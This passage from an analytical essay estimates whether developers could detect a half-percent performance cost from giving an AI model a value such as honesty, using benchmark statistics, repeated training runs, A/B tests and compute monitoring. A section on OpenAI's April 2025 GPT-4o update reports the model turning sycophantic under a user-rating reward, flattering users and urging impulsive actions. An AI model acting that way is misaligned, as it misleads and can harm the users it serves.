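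Six points is twelve times the direct loss in the running example. A developer can avoid most of this problem by testing both variants on the same machines, but an outsider who compares published scores can't. Resource limits could also exaggerate the overhead. If a test stops every agent after an hour, a variant that takes 0.5% longer fails the tasks that the lean variant would have finished in the last 18 seconds. The number of extra failures depends on how many tasks finish that close to the limit.

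Outsiders also face differences in test setup that change scores. Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Scores for open models also depended on which company hosted them, because some hosts cut answers short or returned errors. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test with 198 questions, different prompts and temperatures gave one model average scores from 74% to 80%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

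### Faulty questions

Some benchmark questions have the wrong official answer, and some coding tasks have tests that reject correct solutions. When Khan and Kumar K S had a second language model answer their 322 items, it disagreed with the official answer on nine (2.8%). Crashes have a similar effect. Under Anthropic's strictest resource limit, faults in the test system caused 5.8% of tasks to fail.

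Suppose, as a much worse case, that 30% of the questions are broken in a way that makes the result unrelated to which variant took the test. Only the other 70% can show the loss, so a true loss of 0.5 points appears as 0.35. If the broken questions add as much noise as the working ones, the sample has to grow by a factor of 1/0.7², or about two, from 66,000 questions to 134,000. If the broken questions are ones that every system always fails, they add no noise, and the sample has to grow by only 43%, to about 94,000.

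Wrong answer keys can do more harm. On a true-or-false question with the key reversed, the better variant is marked wrong more often. If 30% of the keys were reversed, those questions would cancel much of the difference measured on the others. Only 40% of the true difference would remain, and the developer would need about six times as many questions to detect it.

### Pooling benchmarks and generating questions

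A developer can combine results from many benchmarks. Wang recommends converting each result into a z-score, the difference divided by its standard error, then adding the z-scores and dividing by the square root of the number of benchmarks. This avoids the common mistake of averaging the raw differences, which gives a small, noisy benchmark as much weight as a large one. MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, has about 10,000 questions and, at 70% accuracy, a standard error of about 0.46 points for a paired difference. HumanEval has 164 questions and a standard error of about 3.6 points. The plain average of the two differences has a standard error of 1.8 points, about four times that of MMLU alone.

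Pooling benchmarks doesn't change the total number of questions required. With one answer per question, detecting a loss of 0.5 points would take about 132 benchmarks of 500 questions each, and detecting a loss of 0.04 points would take more than 20,000.

Eight existing benchmarks, MMLU, DROP, RACE-H, MGSM, HumanEval, SWE-bench Verified, GPQA-Diamond and MATH (a mathematics test with 5,000 problems), have about 31,000 questions between them. If Miller's corrections for grouped questions also hold for differences between variants, these are equivalent to about 20,500 independent questions. At 70% accuracy, with one answer per question, the smallest loss they could detect is about 0.9 points. Averaging many answers per question, with the noise ratio of a typical pair, lowers this to about 0.4 points, which is enough to detect the direct loss. For closely related variants it could fall to about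 0.15 points, still nearly four times too large to detect a loss of 0.04 points.

This assumes that the trait does equal harm on every benchmark. A rule against deception might make a model do worse in negotiations but have no effect on its arithmetic. Adding arithmetic questions to the pool would then dilute the effect, as broken questions would. The developer could look at each benchmark separately, but checking many results produces false alarms. Among 78 comparisons with no true differences, about four would pass the 5% threshold by chance, on average. The simplest correction divides the threshold by 78, which makes the required sample about 2.3 times as large.

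Automatic generation could supply far more questions. Khan and Kumar K S had a language model write 1,420 support messages, each meant for a particular department, and then sort them without seeing the intended departments. They kept the 1,289 messages that the model sorted as intended. At that rate, it would take about 73,000 messages to get 66,000 questions, which is easily feasible.

The difficulty is that generated questions may resemble one another. Suppose a developer writes 660 templates and generates 100 questions from each, and the differences between the variants have a correlation of 0.1 within a template. The number of independent questions these are worth is

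n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of questions per template and ρ is the correlation. The 66,000 questions are worth about 6,100. Generating a million more from the same templates would never bring the total above 6,600, so the developer has to keep inventing new kinds of question.

In some subjects, such as arithmetic and logic puzzles, a program can generate endless new questions and grade them without error. Ten million questions are affordable if each answer is short, so a developer could probably measure even a loss of 0.04 points, but only in those subjects. If the program never generates a negotiation in which lying would help, the test won't detect the performance lost by refusing to lie, however many questions it includes.

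## Could the developer see it in training experiments?

Benchmark scores can show that one finished model is worse than another, but not that the trait caused the difference, because two models trained in the same way also differ a little. To separate the trait's effect from chance, a developer can train several matched models with the trait and several without it, then compare the averages of the two groups, called *arms*. In the arm with the trait, a compute overhead should raise the training loss slightly, and a direct loss of performance should lower the benchmark scores.

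### Why the same recipe gives different models

Random numbers set a model's initial parameters and the order of its training text. A computer generates these numbers from another number, called the *random seed*, so changing the seed produces a different model even if the rest of the training setup stays the same.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured the effect on a model with 300 million parameters, trained on 200 million tokens of text. Over five runs that varied both the initial parameters and the data order, the final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0082 nats. The figure was 0.0076 when only the initial parameters varied and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. If the variances from the two sources added, the combined standard deviation would be about 0.0105. It is lower because training amplifies small disturbances, so either source alone produces nearly the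 full spread.

Giving both variants the same seed has limited benefit for the developer, because the trait itself disturbs training and the two runs may drift apart almost as far as runs with different seeds.

Chance can also ruin a run. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) reports one set of four runs that used text with deliberately added noise and differed only in their seed. Two of the four became unstable. On clean text, none of the 20 seeds produced an unstable run at any model size in the study.

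### An experiment with repeated runs

Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, estimated the size of this noise while testing five published improvements to language models. Each model used about 51 million parameters per token and trained on 300 million tokens. Five improvements, each present or absent, make 32 combinations. Sengupta trained the 16 that contain an odd number of improvements, twice each with different seeds. Each improvement is therefore present in 16 of the 32 runs and absent from the other 16, so every run contributes to all five comparisons.

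Runs of the same recipe had a standard deviation of 0.0036 nats, so a comparison of 16 runs against 16 has a standard error of 0.0013 nats. Sengupta treats differences within 0.0043 nats as possible noise, a margin that allows for making 15 comparisons at once. This margin applies only to averages over all 16 recipes. A developer who trained one recipe with the trait and one without, twice each, would have a standard error of 0.0036 nats and a minimum detectable effect of about 0.010 nats.

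Four of the improvements lowered the loss by clear amounts, from 0.019 to 0.098 nats. The fifth, a gate added to part of the model, is the most like a trait with an overhead, because Sengupta narrowed other layers to make room for it. On average the gate raised the loss by 0.0018 nats, which is well within the margin, so it is unclear whether the gate made the model worse. When Sengupta added the gate alone to the plain model, with one seed, the loss fell by 0.019 nats. A trait might likewise reduce performance more in one training recipe than in another.

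With the half-percent overhead's effect on a model of Chinchilla's size rounded up to 0.0002 nats, the power formula for comparing agents gives

runs per arm = 2 × (2.8 × 0.0036 / 0.0002)² ≈ 5,080

That is over 10,000 runs, but together they would take only about 1/600 of the computing used to train Chinchilla, by the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. A large developer could easily run them all, but it would learn only how the trait affects a model with 51 million parameters.

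The answer also depends on measuring the noise properly. Sengupta first estimated the noise from a single run of each recipe, assuming that most of the effects were zero. This gave about 0.020 nats, which would have raised the number of runs needed to about 157,000 per arm.

More runs do not correct mistakes in the experiment. During development, Sengupta found that faulty software let the model use information about the next token, which made its loss falsely low. The fault appeared only at a particular model width, so tests on narrower models had missed it. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?*, re-examined two training methods whose developers had reported gains over a standard one. The published comparisons stored the standard method's numbers at low precision. Storing them at higher precision lowered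 the standard method's loss by 0.08 to 0.15 nats, hundreds of times the effect of a half-percent overhead.

### Speed contests

Amateurs and researchers regularly find gains of less than 1% in public contests to train a small model quickly. In the best known, the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a model with 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text. The baseline took 45 minutes. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, contestants had cut this to 3 minutes by January 2025 and later to 2 minutes 20 seconds. By May 2026 the record was about 81 seconds.

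The rules, as given in *modded nanogpt*, don't fix a number of runs, but they require enough to show that the average loss is at or below 3.28, with a p-value under 0.01. Without such a rule, contestants could run the same program many times and submit the luckiest result, which Prime Intellect, an AI company, calls "seed hacking". At the noise level reported for this contest, the best of ten runs would typically have a loss about 0.002 nats below the average.

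*modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes how a team of students cut the record from 81.8 to 81.2 seconds, a gain of 0.7%. They ran each idea once to rule out obvious failures, then ran the remaining ideas eight times each. For the final comparison, they ran the old and new programs ten times each. The old program's loss had a standard deviation of 0.00145 nats, and its running time varied by about 0.1 seconds. On their machine the new program was 0.55 seconds faster, a difference more than seven times its standard error.

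The two programs' losses are much harder to tell apart. The new program's average was lower by 0.00076 nats, and the team reports a p-value of 0.0014 beside that figure. Based on the published averages and spreads, this p-value fits a test of the new program against the 3.28 target. A test comparing the two programs' losses gives a p-value of roughly 0.2, which is not significant. The contest doesn't require a lower loss than the previous record, so the submission satisfied the rule.

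The students also cut 30 of the old program's 1,440 training steps, or about 2%, and changed nothing else. This raised the loss by 0.00375 nats. Proportionally, cutting 0.5% of training would raise it by about 0.0009 nats. With noise of 0.0014 nats, a developer could detect that with about 38 runs of each variant, or less than two hours of training time on one eight-chip machine. If the trait instead made the program run 0.5% longer, the delay would be 0.4 seconds, and a developer should be able to detect it with about three timed runs of each variant.

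So a developer who looks for a half-percent overhead in training can measure it, at least for a small model. The contest makes this unusually easy because everyone uses the same data, target and type of chip. Even so, times varied by several times more than the overhead when the program stayed the same. A change in the timing rules moved one record from 2.933 to 2.997 minutes, or 2.2%, and the old program took 80.4 seconds on the students' own machine and 85.9 on a rented one.

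OpenAI deliberately excludes gains this small from the records in another contest, Parameter Golf. Contestants have ten minutes to train a model, and *record submissions* must show an improvement of at least 0.005 nats, with a p-value below 0.01. In the speedrun, half a percent of training yielded less than a fifth of that improvement.

### Larger models

A frontier developer would need the same precision, but its training runs are far more expensive. The evidence is mixed on whether larger models give less noisy results.

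| Training run | Standard deviation of final loss (nats) | Runs per arm to detect 0.0002 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters, speedrun | 0.0014 | 770 |
| 51 million parameters, Sengupta's recipes | 0.0036 | 5,080 |
| 300 million parameters, 200 million tokens | 0.0082 | 26,400 |
| 134 million parameters, split over 16 linked copies | up to 0.011 | up to 47,400 |

The last row comes from a four-seed experiment cited in *SPICE* (2026). Model size doesn't explain the order of the rows, so at these sizes the details of the training recipe probably matter more.

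There is some evidence that small costs are easier to detect in larger models, because these may vary less between training runs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger models trained with different seeds became more similar again in their predictions late in training, while smaller models never did. In image generation, however, *The FID Lottery* (2026) found that a standard quality score varied between seeds by 1 to 2% of its average, at every model size and amount of training.

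For benchmark scores, the most detailed figures on noise come from *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers trained 20 models with a billion parameters each, ten with different initial parameters and ten with different data orders, which took 23,000 GPU hours. The noise between these runs closely followed how much a single model's score moves between *checkpoints*, the copies that developers save during training. Checkpoint noise can be measured from one training run, so the researchers could estimate noise for models that take too much compute to train repeatedly. The table gives the standard deviation over the last 30 checkpoints, as a percentage of the score.

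| Benchmark | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 1.0% | 2.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 2.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.4% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 3.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.3% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 2.4% |

As models grow, the noise falls steeply in mathematics and programming, where small models score badly, but it hardly changes from 7 to 32 billion parameters on HellaSwag and ARC Challenge. For a model that scores 80%, a direct loss of half a percentage point is about 0.6% of the score. If the noise between runs is as large as the noise between checkpoints, detecting that loss at 32 billion parameters would take about four runs per arm on HellaSwag and about 230 on GSM8K.

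Averaging over many tasks makes a direct loss easier to see. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested a method that first trains a model on artificial sequences of symbols. The ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, trained with three different seeds, averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 points over a range of tasks. Compared with the ordinary run that used the same seed, the method raised the average by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. Comparing runs with the same seed evidently cancelled some of the noise. If the differences usually vary this little, three pairs of runs might be enough to reveal a loss of half a point on the same tasks, though three seeds give only a rough idea of the spread. A loss of 0.04 points would take about 65 pairs.

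Few developers repeat large training runs. *SPICE* reports one seed per setting and cites other recent studies that also used single seeds at some model sizes because of the cost. It also rounds losses to two decimal places, which hides an effect of 0.0002 nats.

A developer normally trains a new frontier model once. If it paid for a second full run without the trait, it could detect a difference of 0.00014 nats with 80% power only if the noise between runs were below 0.000035 nats. That is 40 times smaller than the noise in the speedrun and 100 times smaller than the noise in Sengupta's experiment. The developer would also have to know the noise in advance, because it can't be estimated from one run with the trait and one without.

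### Predicting a large model from small ones

The usual alternative is to test small models and extrapolate. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) did this for a European project that builds open language models. They fitted formulas to models with 47 million to 983 million parameters, then used them to predict the loss of a model with 1.7 billion. The Chinchilla formula was typically off by 0.0174 nats. A newer formula, which lets the benefits of model size and data depend on each other, was off by 0.0056 nats. Even the smaller error is 40 times the effect of a half-percent overhead on the loss of a model of Chinchilla's size.

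The choice of formula also affects the predicted increase in loss from the overhead. At Chinchilla's training compute, the newer formula predicts an increase of about 0.00026 nats instead of 0.00014. This estimate extrapolates the formula to nearly 200 times the compute of the largest training run in the study, and Ajroldi and colleagues doubt that such fits hold at much larger scales.

A developer only has to predict the gap in loss between two variants, and much of the error in predicting each variant's loss may be common to both. But the gap can change with scale. Hu and colleagues tested a constraint that forces groups of a model's weights to be independent of one another. One version of the constraint raised the loss by 0.0052 nats at 360 million parameters, 0.0019 at 1.3 billion and 0.0008 at 3.1 billion. A developer who assumed the smallest model's penalty would stay the same at larger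 sizes would have overstated the largest model's penalty more than sixfold.

A training method that is ahead early on can fall behind with more training. Hu and colleagues found that a method called POET beat the standard method by 0.37 nats after 0.59 billion tokens and by 0.061 after 2 billion, but was behind by 0.008 after 6 billion and by 0.019 after 30 billion. A developer who stopped at 2 billion tokens would have wrongly concluded that POET was better. The analysis *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* warns that the speedrun has the same limitation, since a contest with a fixed model size can't capture effects that depend on scale.

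Benchmark scores are even harder to extrapolate. Heineman and colleagues used models with up to about a billion parameters to predict the scores of one with 13 billion. The predictions were off by 1.4% on HellaSwag, 4.3% on MMLU and 38.6% on GSM8K. They also tested whether small models' scores could show which of two training sets was better. Using the average score over 30 tasks, the results from models with 150 million parameters matched the ranking from models with a billion in 77% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Measuring the probability of the right answer, instead of counting right answers, raised this to 84%. Most of these training sets probably differ in their effect on performance by far more than a half-percent overhead would cause, so a ranking of two variants separated only by that overhead would be much closer to a guess.

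### Measured costs of safety training

Developers often add values to a model after its main training, through *fine-tuning*, a shorter round of training on selected examples. Researchers have measured the resulting loss in performance, which they call the "alignment tax" or "safety tax". *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training.

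Some reported drops are large. *Safety Tax* (2025) trained two reasoning models, including a 32-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, to refuse harmful requests. Their accuracy on reasoning tests fell by 15.2 and 14.6 points, each about thirty times the half-point direct loss. Training on safety examples that included reasoning reduced accuracy less, but left the models less safe than the refusal training did.

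An experiment like this could not have reliably detected a loss of half a point, because scores vary between fine-tuning runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same recipe with different seeds and found that scores varied about twice as much as the usual error bar would suggest. That error bar covers only the choice of test questions. On a test of 500 questions with 70% accuracy, the standard deviation between runs would be about 4 points. The minimum detectable effect when comparing one fine-tuned model with the original would then be about 11 points. A fall of 15 points would stand out, but detecting a loss of half a point would take some 530 fine-tuning runs.

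How much scores vary between training runs depends heavily on the test. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found a standard deviation of 3.6 points over five fine-tuning seeds on COPA, a test of reasoning about cause and effect. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned their 3.1-billion-parameter models, accuracy averaged over eight tasks differed by at most 0.4 points between most variants, well within the variation between runs. If a broad average like this varied by 1 point between runs, about 32 runs would reveal a half-point loss. A large developer could probably afford that many, since fine-tuning costs much less than training from scratch.

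Under the definition in *SAVeR²*, safety training that did no harm would still appear to carry a tax in about half of single runs, because chance lowers a score as often as it raises it.

Much of the measured tax also seems to come from the training method rather than the values. Safety training examples usually come from another model or from people, and their style differs from the model's own. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) rewrote such examples to resemble the model's own output. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% on one set of examples and 21.2% on another, while keeping the safety gains. In Carlsmith's terms, this part of the tax came from pointing the model at its values.

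According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), earlier attempts to reduce the loss of general performance did not fully remove it. The values themselves could cause some of the slight loss that remained, and the smaller that loss becomes, the more training runs a developer needs to detect it.

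## Could a live experiment on users see it?

A developer can also run an *A/B test*, a live experiment that randomly assigns users to one of two versions and compares what they do. This measures things that bring in money, such as subscriptions and return visits, which test scores predict only loosely. But people vary much more than test questions do. Each person also normally sees only one version, so the developer loses the advantage of a paired comparison.

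### How an A/B test works

The developer picks a measure, such as the share of free users who subscribe within a month, and the smallest change in it that would matter. Software then assigns each user to one of the two versions. When RedNote, a Chinese social media app, tested an AI search model, it sorted users into groups by a number computed from their IDs, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026). Each group received 10% of live traffic, and all groups ran over the same period, so a holiday or a news event would affect them equally. At the end, the developer checks whether the difference between the group averages is significant, as with benchmark scores.

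The number of users needed follows from the power formula for comparing two agents, with users in place of runs. The constant in that formula, 2 × 2.8², is 15.7. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, round this up to 16, which gives

n = 16 × σ² / difference²

for each arm, where σ is the standard deviation of the measure from user to user. Suppose 5% of users subscribe, and a trait lowers that rate by half a percent of its value, to 4.975%. The variance is 0.05 × 0.95, so the developer needs

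n = 16 × 0.0475 / 0.00025² ≈ 12 million users per arm

Revenue per user is often noisier, because most people spend nothing and a few spend a great deal. If its standard deviation is ten times its average, detecting a 0.5% fall takes

n = 16 × (10 / 0.005)² = 64 million users per arm

Revenue per user is less noisy for a business that sells only subscriptions. If every subscriber paid the same price, it would be exactly as noisy as the subscription rate, and 12 million users per arm would again be enough.

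Adding users to an experiment does not correct a fault in how they are assigned to versions. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a Wikimedia Foundation test of a donation box with rounded corners. The test showed an implausible effect of −15%, thirty times the size of a half-percent loss. A statistician then noticed that the share of data from the new version had fluctuated between 50% and 100%, when it should have stayed at 50%.

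### Which developers have enough users

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and about 1.2 billion in September 2026. Across both arms, the subscription test would need 2% of those 1.2 billion users, and the revenue test about 11%. If OpenAI put 10% of its users in each arm, the minimum detectable effect would be about 0.16% for the subscription rate and 0.37% for revenue.

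But a half-percent compute overhead won't necessarily change subscriptions by half a percent. Suppose a direct loss of half a point in scores lowers subscriptions by half a percent, and smaller losses have proportionally smaller effects. The compute overhead's effect on scores is about 24 times smaller, so detecting it through subscriptions would take about 7 billion users in each arm. A live test is more likely to reveal the overhead in the two arms' server costs than in users' behavior.

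A supplier with a few thousand business customers can detect only much larger effects. With 4,000 customers split evenly between two arms, and a standard deviation of spending three times the average, the minimum detectable effect is 27%. Large customers cause much of this variation. If one customer brings in 5% of revenue and the remaining revenue is split evenly between the arms, the arm with that customer earns about 10% more than the other, whichever version it gets.

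Even a company with far more business customers would struggle to detect a small performance cost. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a ten-week test in 2024 of a model that writes advertisements, which Meta, the owner of Facebook, ran on 34,849 American advertisers. For a measure whose standard deviation equals its average, the smallest effect that a test of that size can reliably detect is about 3%.

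The supplier could randomise individual requests instead of customers, which might give it millions of observations. It could then compare the two versions on events within a request, such as whether the generated code ran, but not on contract renewals, because each customer would have used both versions before deciding.

Developers also have to decide which changes to test. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) reports that each experiment on one conversational assistant uses traffic, takes several days and competes for a limited slot. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* adds that A/B tests can take weeks to reach significance and cover only changes that a company deploys.

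### When millions of people are too few

Advertisers face a similar problem, since a campaign pays for itself by making a small difference to spending that varies widely. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) analysed 25 experiments with large American retailers and brokerages, which together spent $2.8 million on the advertisements. The experimenters randomly assigned people to see a campaign or not, then compared what the two groups bought or how many opened accounts. For the retailers, they could link the advertisements to purchases in shops as well as online.

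*On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013), an earlier version of the study, works through a typical retail campaign that cost $0.14 per person. Customers spent $7 on average over the period, with a standard deviation of $75, and the retailer kept about half of each sale as gross profit. The campaign had to raise sales by $0.28 per person to break even and by $0.35 to earn a 25% return.

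Detecting a $0.35 effect takes about 735,000 people per arm by the rule of 16, which is enough to show that the campaign affected sales. Distinguishing a 25% return from breaking even requires detecting a seven-cent difference, which takes about 18 million people per arm. That difference is 1% of average sales, twice the proportional change in the half-percent example.

The typical campaign reached over a million people, yet the median 95% confidence interval for the return on investment was about 100 percentage points wide. A measured return of 25% was therefore compatible with anything from a 25% loss to a 75% profit. Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. None could reliably distinguish a 10% return from breaking even, and the median retail experiment would have had to be 61 times larger to do so.

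Lewis and Rao conclude that such scarce information leaves little "selective pressure" on how much firms advertise. They found that similar firms in the same industry spent very different amounts on it. This is some evidence that a cost can persist when companies cannot measure it, although the firms may have had different reasons to advertise.

### Reducing the noise

A developer can't make people less variable, but much of the variation between them existed before the test began. Deng, Xu and colleagues, in *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data*, proposed a method called CUPED that removes the part of each user's result that past behaviour predicts:

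adjusted result = result − θ × (past behaviour − average past behaviour)

Here θ is the slope of the line that best predicts the result from past behaviour. Random assignment makes past behaviour equal in both arms on average, so the adjustment removes noise without favouring either version. If r is the correlation between past behaviour and the result, the remaining variance is (1 − r²) times the original.

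On Microsoft's search engine Bing, CUPED reduced variance by about 50%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7. The same reduction would cut the revenue test from 64 million to 32 million users per arm. Major experimentation platforms have since adopted or extended the method, according to Deng, Xifara and colleagues (2023). CUPED helps less when past behaviour predicts little, and can't help with new users, who have no history.

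Business spending is often more predictable. If last year's spending correlates at 0.95 with this year's, CUPED leaves about a tenth of the variance and lowers the supplier's minimum detectable effect from 27% to about 8%. To detect an effect of half a percent with 4,000 customers, the supplier would need a correlation of about 0.9998.

If a trait affects only a few users, leaving out everyone else helps more. Suppose a rule against deception affects only 2% of users and lowers the overall subscription rate by 0.5%. The rate among those users must then have fallen by 25%, which a developer could detect with about 4,900 of them in each arm. Finding that many would take about 243,000 users per arm, a fiftieth of the original 12 million.

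To make that comparison, the developer has to identify the same kind of user in both arms, for example by having the lean variant record when the rule would have applied. Advertisers use a similar technique called ghost ads, which records who in the control group would have seen the ad. Google has run at least 432 experiments this way, according to *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019). The technique doesn't help with a compute overhead that affects every request.

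### False alarms and exaggerated effects

When few of the changes a company tests make any difference, many of its statistically significant results are false positives. Kohavi and colleagues give a success rate of 8% for changes to search at Airbnb, the home rental company. In 1,000 tests with 80% power, 80 changes would be real improvements, and 64 of those would reach significance. About 23 of the other 920 would appear to be improvements by chance, so 26% of the apparent successes would be false. With 20% power, 59% would be false.

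These figures depend on estimated success rates, but actual experiments give a similar result. *False Discovery in A/B Testing* analysed 2,766 experiments on a commercial platform and estimated that 18 to 25% of the effects significant at the 5% level were not real.

Weak tests also exaggerate the real effects they detect. With a million users per arm, the subscription test has a standard error of 0.62% of the subscription rate. It would detect a true fall of 0.5% only about 13% of the time, and only when chance made the measured fall at least 1.2%. A developer who trusted that estimate would think the trait reduced subscriptions at least twice as much as it really did.

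A published study reported that rounding the corners of buttons raised clicks by 55%, based on 919 visits to a website. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues repeated the test on three sites with between 1.9 and 2.8 million users each. They estimated gains of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them statistically significant. Judging by the published p-values, only one of these large tests could reliably have detected a change of half a percent.

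Yet small gains make up much of the progress on large websites. Kohavi and colleagues report that effects at Bing rarely exceed 0.3%. At Airbnb, 250 search experiments over 18 months improved bookings and similar outcomes by a total of 6%. About 20 of them (8%) succeeded, adding 0.3% each on average. Companies like these already look for differences smaller than half a percent and keep the changes that seem to help.

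### Published tests of language models

Published experiments on AI products have measured changes as large as almost 20% and as small as a few hundredths of a percent. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes chat models that Meta trained to be engaging and released on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In seven-day A/B tests, seven of eight new models increased engagement, by up to 8.8% on a measure of breadth and 19.4% on a measure of depth. Each release combined many changes, so these results do not show how sensitive the tests would be to one small trait.

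*WeSearch* (2026) reports gains much closer to half a percent from a search system at the Chinese messaging service WeChat. In a month-long test on all the relevant traffic, the system produced significant increases of 0.68% in the click-through rate and 0.71% in the time users spent on the results page.

*SERM* (2026), on another search model, reports a far smaller effect, a 0.0359% gain in the share of users still active after 14 days, with a p-value of 0.0278. Those two numbers imply a standard error of about 0.016% and a minimum detectable effect of about 0.05%, so the experiment would very likely have detected a change of half a percent on that measure. The reported gain is less certain, because it is smaller than the minimum detectable effect and would not remain statistically significant after the simplest correction for the four results the study lists.

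Companies have more reason to publish gains than losses, so these cases probably overstate how often a new model improves on the old one. But they show that some companies can measure changes of well below half a percent in user behaviour.

### How release rules treat a small loss

Suppose a developer adds a trait for reasons other than revenue and will release the new version unless an A/B test finds it significantly worse. Under this rule, a trait that lowers subscriptions is more likely to pass if the test is small. If the trait lowers them by 0.5%, it would pass 87% of the time with a million users per arm and about 20% of the time with 12 million.

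With a *non-inferiority margin*, a method common in drug trials, the developer sets the largest loss it would accept and releases the new version only if the 95% confidence interval rules out a loss that large, so an inconclusive result blocks the release. The table shows the chance that the trait with a true loss of 0.5% would pass each rule.

| Users per arm | "Not significantly worse" | Margin of 0.5% | Margin of 1% |
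|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 87% | 2.5% | 13% |
| 12 million | 20% | 2.5% | 80% |
| 50 million | under 0.1% | 2.5% | over 99.9% |

A strict margin requires a large test. With a million users per arm, a margin of 0.5% would block a completely harmless change 87% of the time. The developer needs about 12 million users per arm to let four out of five harmless changes through. A looser margin of 1% permits a half-percent loss, so a larger test makes the trait more likely to pass.

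Losses that are acceptable one at a time can add up. If each of twenty releases lowers subscriptions by 0.5%, the combined loss is

1 − 0.995^20 ≈ 9.5%

Every one of the twenty could pass a 1% margin, because each test compares the new version only with the one just before it.

A developer can measure the combined effect of its releases by keeping a *holdout group*, a random set of users who stay on the old version while everyone else gets the new ones. Because a loss of 9.5% is much larger than one of 0.5%, a holdout of about 17,000 users would be enough to detect it when compared with a much larger group of other users. However, the holdout measures all the changes together. If twenty improvements of 0.3% accompanied one half-percent loss, the total would be a gain of 5.6% instead of 6.2%, and the developer couldn't tell from that figure that the trait had reduced it. To isolate the trait's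 effect, the developer would need a lean variant that received every other update.

Live experiments are harder to run on AI models than on web pages. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) reports that business AI platforms often can't keep a control group on an old model, because of maintenance costs and because customers would get different experiences. Once everyone has the new model, the company has to rely on comparisons without random assignment, such as usage before and after the release. These comparisons can be badly wrong when the true effect is small. In an example from Lewis and Rao, an advertiser targets people who are 10% more likely to buy anyway, and the resulting bias is about 600 times the effect the advertisement needs to break even.

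### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A live experiment can also favour a version that the developer later regrets. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. The company combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

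Benchmark results generally looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI chose to launch because users had responded well. The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began to restore the previous version.

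A larger A/B test would probably not have prevented this. OpenAI's tests track ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use, so adding users would have made the estimate of how much people liked the update more precise. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

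A value such as honesty could therefore appear to make a model worse in a live experiment even if it used no extra compute and did not reduce the quality of the work. If a variant without that value flattered users and got better ratings, a developer who followed the ratings would remove the honesty. But developers can overrule the ratings. After the rollback, OpenAI committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good.

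## Could it be read from computing bills instead?

A developer can also look for a compute overhead in the processor time a system uses, instead of in test scores or users' behaviour. Meta has looked for small increases in the computing its software needs for more than seven years, and its two detection systems regularly find increases far below half a percent. These results are the strongest evidence that small performance costs can be detected.

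Engineers use *regression* to mean a change that makes a deployed system slower, more expensive or worse. Meta's hardest case is FrontFaaS, a platform that runs code for many of the company's products on more than half a million servers. A half-percent regression there would waste about 2,500 servers.

### Testing before release

*ServiceLab* (Chow, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta tests code changes before releasing them. The ServiceLab system records a sample of real requests, then compares the old and new code by sending both the same requests at the same time on separate machines.

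Much of the noise comes from differences between machines. ServiceLab runs tests on machines borrowed from Meta's general pool, where even those of the same type differ in speed. Chow and colleagues analysed millions of test records to find which differences matter. On a processor benchmark, the type of server, the processor design and the version of the operating system's core explained 87% of the variation. For real applications, the data centre's location also mattered, as did "turbo" mode, which lets a processor speed up for a while. With turbo off, results typically varied by 5.7% between matched machines, about as much as between runs on a single machine (5.9%).

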